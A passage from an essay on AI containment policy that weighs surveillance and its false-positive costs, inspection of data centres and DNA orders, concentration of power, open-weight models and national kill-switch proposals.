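Many people object that containment would be worse than the danger, since it could require the surveillance state that Suleyman and Bhaskar fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagined an extreme form of this surveillance, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device that constantly films and records them. He argued that some possible technologies would leave civilisation with few other ways to survive, though he did not recommend building a panopticon right away.

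Such surveillance would also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a billion AI users are planning a massacre, and that a monitoring system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 99 of the plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so about 999 of every 1,000 suspects would be innocent. Police could not investigate them all properly, and a government that wanted to search its critics' computers would always have an excuse.

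The best alternative to watching people is to watch data centres and DNA orders. Inspectors can check a data centre without reading anyone's messages, and a person with instructions for a pathogen still has to obtain the DNA. But this approach fails for cyberattacks, which need no special materials, and it becomes less effective as training gets cheaper.

Concentration of power is harder to answer. If only a few licensed companies may have the best AI, they and the states that control them gain power over everyone else. Mallaby expects AI to concentrate power in the United States and China anyway, because both could cut other countries off. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a European company that had built its business on them would have lost its supplier overnight. A downloaded model can't be cut off this way. This is the best argument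 for open weights, and people who want to restrict them tend to pass over it too quickly.

Bremmer and Suleyman would include scientists, trade unions and civil society groups in the decisions, but leave the final say with states. Mallaby makes a more concrete proposal. He would let a country with a competent AI safety institute operate its own kill switch for the models its companies use, in return for joining a non-proliferation agreement. This would protect a French factory from an erratic American president, and the French government could still shut off access for a French criminal who misused the model. It would not help a country without such an institute, or one whose government was itself the danger.

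Refusing to contain AI would not necessarily spread power evenly either, because the companies with the most chips can run the most copies of a model even if everybody is free to download it. So the objection is strongest against restricting ordinary open models, which give many people some independence and add little danger. It is much weaker against keeping a model's weights private once tests show that the model could help somebody start a pandemic.
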